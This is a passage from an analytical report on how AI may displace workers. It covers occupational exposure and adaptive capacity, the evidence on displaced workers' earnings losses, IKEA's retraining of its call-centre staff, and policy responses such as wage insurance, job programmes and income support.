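where nⱼ is the number of jobs in another occupation j, sⱼ is how similar its skills are on a scale from 0 to 1, and gⱼ is its projected growth to 2034. Suppose a clerk could move into two occupations with 100 jobs each. One has a similarity of 0.9 but will shrink by 10 percent, and the other has a similarity of 0.5 but will grow by 20 percent. T is then 0.67 instead of the simple average of 0.70, because the closer match is in the shrinking occupation.

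Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. The table shows some of the occupations at each end. A capacity score of 14 means about 14 percent of US workers are in occupations with a lower score.

| Occupation | Tasks exposed to AI (%) | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
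|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Information security analysts | 54 | 97 | 179,000 |
| Financial analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web and interface designers | 68 | 100 | 111,000 |

The figure of 6.1 million depends on the cutoff. Receptionists, translators and insurance claims clerks are just above it, and including them would add 1.2 million workers. Customer service representatives are not in the group either, although AI is already taking over part of their work. The index doesn't predict who will lose a job, and Manning and Aguirre don't claim that it does.

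Workers with high adaptive capacity may also take a long time to find work. Of the four measures, savings correlate most strongly with AI exposure (0.59, compared with 0.23 for transferable skills), and savings let people search for longer. In the research that Manning and Aguirre review, severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened the search but led to no meaningful gain in pay. A financial analyst with a high score may therefore get through a layoff comfortably and still be out of work for longer than a clerk who has to take the first offer.

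Evidence on how education affects displaced workers' pay losses is mixed. One study found that displaced workers with degrees took pay cuts of 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for high-school dropouts. Another found smaller losses among more educated workers.

Most of the evidence behind the index comes from isolated layoffs, when related occupations were stable. Manning and colleagues warn that the index may be less informative if AI affects several related occupations at once. A secretary can normally become an office clerk or receptionist, but all three jobs are highly exposed to AI. If many clerks moved into child care instead, competition for jobs would make child care workers vulnerable too, even if AI can do little of their work.

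### What job loss costs

Much of the research on displaced workers follows a method that *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) applied to Pennsylvania payroll records from 1974 to 1986. The paper looks at workers who had been at one firm for at least six years by 1980 and then left while its workforce was shrinking by 30 percent or more from its 1970s peak. Most of them had probably not chosen to leave. It compares them with workers who stayed with the same employer throughout.

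The table shows average yearly earnings, in 1987 dollars, for those who left in the last quarter of 1981.

| | Displaced workers | Workers who stayed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 average | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

Displaced workers' estimated loss is the growth in the gap between their pay and that of workers who kept their jobs. By 1986 this gap had grown by about $5,200, or 24 percent of what the displaced workers used to earn. Comparing their 1986 pay with their own earlier pay would give a loss of only about $2,100, because it leaves out the raises they would have received. Across everyone displaced between 1980 and 1986, losses five years later averaged about 25 percent of 1979 earnings. Even people who found work in the same industry had large losses.

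These workers were only about 18 percent of all those displaced in the period, and less established workers probably lost less. But Jacobson and colleagues also excluded about a quarter of the long-serving workers who left their employers, because they never again appeared in the state's wage records. Counting their earnings as zero would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points. Some of them had moved away or become self-employed, and others had stopped working. Those who stopped working matter most for the employment level, but the records can't distinguish them from the rest.

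Later estimates are similar or somewhat lower. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) finds that workers displaced in Washington State during the Great Recession still earned 16 percent less than comparable workers five years later, and attributes the losses mainly to lower hourly pay. So displaced workers can be counted as employed again while still earning less than they would have if they had kept their jobs.

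Technology seems to make displaced workers' earnings losses worse. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) uses the skills listed in online vacancies to measure how much each occupation has changed, and finds that this change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. When new jobs in their old occupation require skills they don't have, workers move to occupations that still use their old skills but pay less. Goldman Sachs economists found that the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less over ten years than those of workers who were never displaced (Fortune, 2026). Among workers displaced in the past, recent graduates coped best.

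### Who recovers

Individual outcomes vary widely around these averages. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) followed workers from every firm that closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. The most common loss over five years was three months' pay, or about 5 percent, and roughly a quarter of workers gained. A minority with catastrophic losses raised the average loss.

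The quarter of workers who lost the least earnings and the quarter who lost the most were similar in age, sex and education. Over five years, they also changed occupation, industry and region about equally often, but at different times. Those who lost least moved straight after the closure, while those who lost most went through long unemployment and unstable jobs. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, also found that workers who spent little or no time out of work after a mass layoff had no earnings loss on average.

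Pushing displaced workers into new jobs quickly might prevent some of the damage, but neither study shows that slow searchers would have done as well as fast ones if they had moved sooner. People who find work quickly may be the ones employers most want, or they may be lucky.

Age makes a clearer difference to whether displaced workers have a job at all. In studies that Manning and Aguirre review, workers aged 51 to 65 were still 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job four years after a mass layoff. Those under 50 had almost no lasting employment loss, largely because they were more willing to move. In another study, displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35 to 44. If AI mainly displaces older clerks, some of them will probably leave the labour force, as the older telephone operators did.

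### People who never get the first job

All of these studies cover people who already had jobs. Much of the evidence on AI so far points to a different group, young people whom employers don't hire. They have no old salary to compare with a new one, so no estimate of displacement losses includes them.

The closest comparison is with people who graduate in a recession, who can earn less for years afterwards. Small early losses add up over a career. Goldman Sachs found that young graduates recover well from displacement, but this is only partly reassuring. Those graduates had already started work, and the technologies that displaced them did not target the junior tasks that now seem most exposed.

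Hiring fewer juniors now also means fewer experienced workers later. If a profession hires 1,000 juniors a year and half become senior after five years, cutting hiring by a fifth means 100 fewer new senior workers a year from the sixth year on. A firm that foresees this might still not hire, because rivals can poach the people it trains. The shortage could eventually raise senior pay and revive junior hiring, unless AI can do senior work by then.

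### IKEA's call centres

The best-known example of a company moving staff out of work that AI took over is IKEA. It introduced a customer-service bot called Billie in 2021. Within two years, Billie could help 47 percent of the customers who used it, and the figure is now 74 percent. Zillman (2026) reports in *Inside Ikea’s big bet on humans in the age of AI* that IKEA retrained about 8,500 call-centre staff over two years instead of laying them off. Some now handle complicated problems, and others help customers plan rooms and sell them furniture. Their courses covered the company's planning software, its products and how to ask customers about their homes. New hires now finish the training in five to six weeks.

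Sales through these remote centres rose from €1.08 billion to €1.25 billion in the last fiscal year, and IKEA says they have grown by 15 to 20 percent a year for three years. PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* gives a figure of €1.3 billion for fiscal 2022, but growth at the reported pace would imply only €0.7–0.8 billion that year. The two figures probably reflect different definitions of remote sales, so the growth rate is uncertain.

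The IKEA case shows that a company can find profitable work for people whose routine tasks it automates, when the new work uses what they already know. The staff kept the same employer and products and needed only weeks of training, a much smaller change than moving from clerk to electrician. The timing was also unusually good, because calls had risen to as much as three times normal volume when the pandemic pushed shoppers online.

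But the published figures don't show how many of the 8,500 are still there, or how many people the centres would have hired without the bot. Some of the new sales may also have replaced sales at IKEA's own stores or at competitors. IKEA's main retail and franchising companies laid off hundreds of office staff this spring, though they did not attribute the cuts to AI. Because they are privately owned, they are freer than a listed company to try something shareholders might dislike. The chief digital officer of the company that runs most stores did not rule out more layoffs.

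Trattner (2026), in *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, argues that the retained staff mostly handle what the bot got wrong or couldn't judge. This understates the sales work, but Trattner identifies a real risk, since every improvement in the bot leaves staff fewer errors and judgment calls to handle.

### Policies if the new jobs exist

If AI causes churn without net loss, the main task for policy is to get people into the new jobs sooner and with smaller pay cuts. Retraining, the obvious way to do this, has a mixed record. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, failed to reach many of the people it was meant to help. The paper recommends faster help on a scale that matches the disruption. Hanushek and colleagues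 found that few displaced German workers went back into education, so offering courses may not be enough.

Training low-wage workers for particular industries can raise their earnings. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Lawrence Katz and three colleagues, reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that earnings rose by more than a tenth, and by about a third in the best cases. But the programmes screened applicants for motivation and basic skills, so the results may not apply to a 55-year-old payroll clerk who never wanted to change careers.

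*Wage insurance* pays displaced workers part of the difference when they accept a lower-paid job. A US scheme for trade-displaced workers aged 50 and over covered half the difference for up to two years, up to $10,000 in all. A clerk who went from $44,000 to $34,000 would receive $5,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit and found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. The scheme also paid for itself. This is probably the best evidence for any policy aimed at the group most likely to leave the labour force, though the programme was small. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) estimates the cost of a form of transition support for workers displaced by AI.

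Denmark combines fairly easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and help with finding work. Insured workers can receive up to 90 percent of their previous pay, subject to a cap, for up to two years. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau and colleagues, 2023) compares seven European countries and finds the smallest earnings losses in Denmark and Sweden, and losses three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Sweden protects permanent employees from dismissal more strictly than Denmark does, so the support probably matters more than the easy firing. The time limit matters too, because in models where layoffs destroy skills, generous benefits with no time limit can lead to long-term unemployment. The Danish system also does little for people who were never hired, and small Danish firms that adopted AI fell behind mainly by hiring less.

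Governments can also make it easier to change jobs, for example by limiting contracts that bar staff from joining competitors, recognising professional licences from other states, or allowing more housing where jobs are growing. The German workers who moved quickly did best, and the US industries that gained from AI did so only in states where workers already changed jobs often. Both findings are correlations, but these reforms would be useful even if AI had no effect on employment.

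### Policies if losses outrun gains

If 100 people compete for 60 jobs, better training mostly changes which 60 get them. People who expect net job loss therefore argue about whether governments should create jobs or replace lost income.

In *On AI*, Gene Sperling (2026), an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, argues for putting jobs ahead of universal basic income and its newer variants, such as an "AI dividend" or equal shares in AI companies. He thinks these proposals give too little weight to the purpose and social contact that people get from work, and neglect full employment, which gives workers the bargaining power to share in productivity gains. He also argues that paying everyone equally would use up money that could create jobs, including badly needed ones in care and education.

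Paying $1,000 a month to each of the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. The government could fund a million jobs at $60,000 a year each for about a fiftieth of that. A payment only to people with low incomes would cost far less than a universal one, so the difference between its cost and that of the jobs would be smaller.

Full employment would also help people change occupation, because employers may be more willing to train a former secretary when they can't find enough suitable applicants. Policies based on the two views therefore overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest.

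Sperling draws his historical evidence from the New Deal. President Franklin Roosevelt chose work programmes over cheques, although his aides told him cheques would be cheaper. Research that Sperling cites found that participants in one programme, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. The corps mainly enrolled young men, so this is encouraging for people who can't get a first job but is weak evidence about older clerks. The care jobs Sperling favours might suit many clerks better than electrical work, but much care work pays less than they earn now. Unless the government raised that pay, clerks who took those jobs would lose income.

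The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) calls for a mass employment programme funded by taxing AI. Other proposals start with income support. Bruenig's *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026) argues that existing tools such as unemployment benefits and guaranteed health care can handle any amount of AI unemployment, and that higher productivity makes them easier to afford. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) puts financial support first as the more tractable problem, but says society should keep looking for ways to maintain full employment. Anthropic sells AI, and tax-funded income support would limit AI use less than rules about jobs would.

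*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, compares 24 policies using an automated evaluation. It favours industrial policy together with a negative income tax, a payment to people on low incomes that shrinks as they earn more. People wouldn't have to prove that they lost a job to AI, so the payment would also reach those who were never hired. It would do little to help a clerk find a new occupation.

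Those who see little effect from AI on jobs so far have reason to prefer measures that cost money only if workers need them, such as unemployment benefits and wage insurance. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, doesn't expect AI to create a permanently idle class but still wants the government to repair the safety net.
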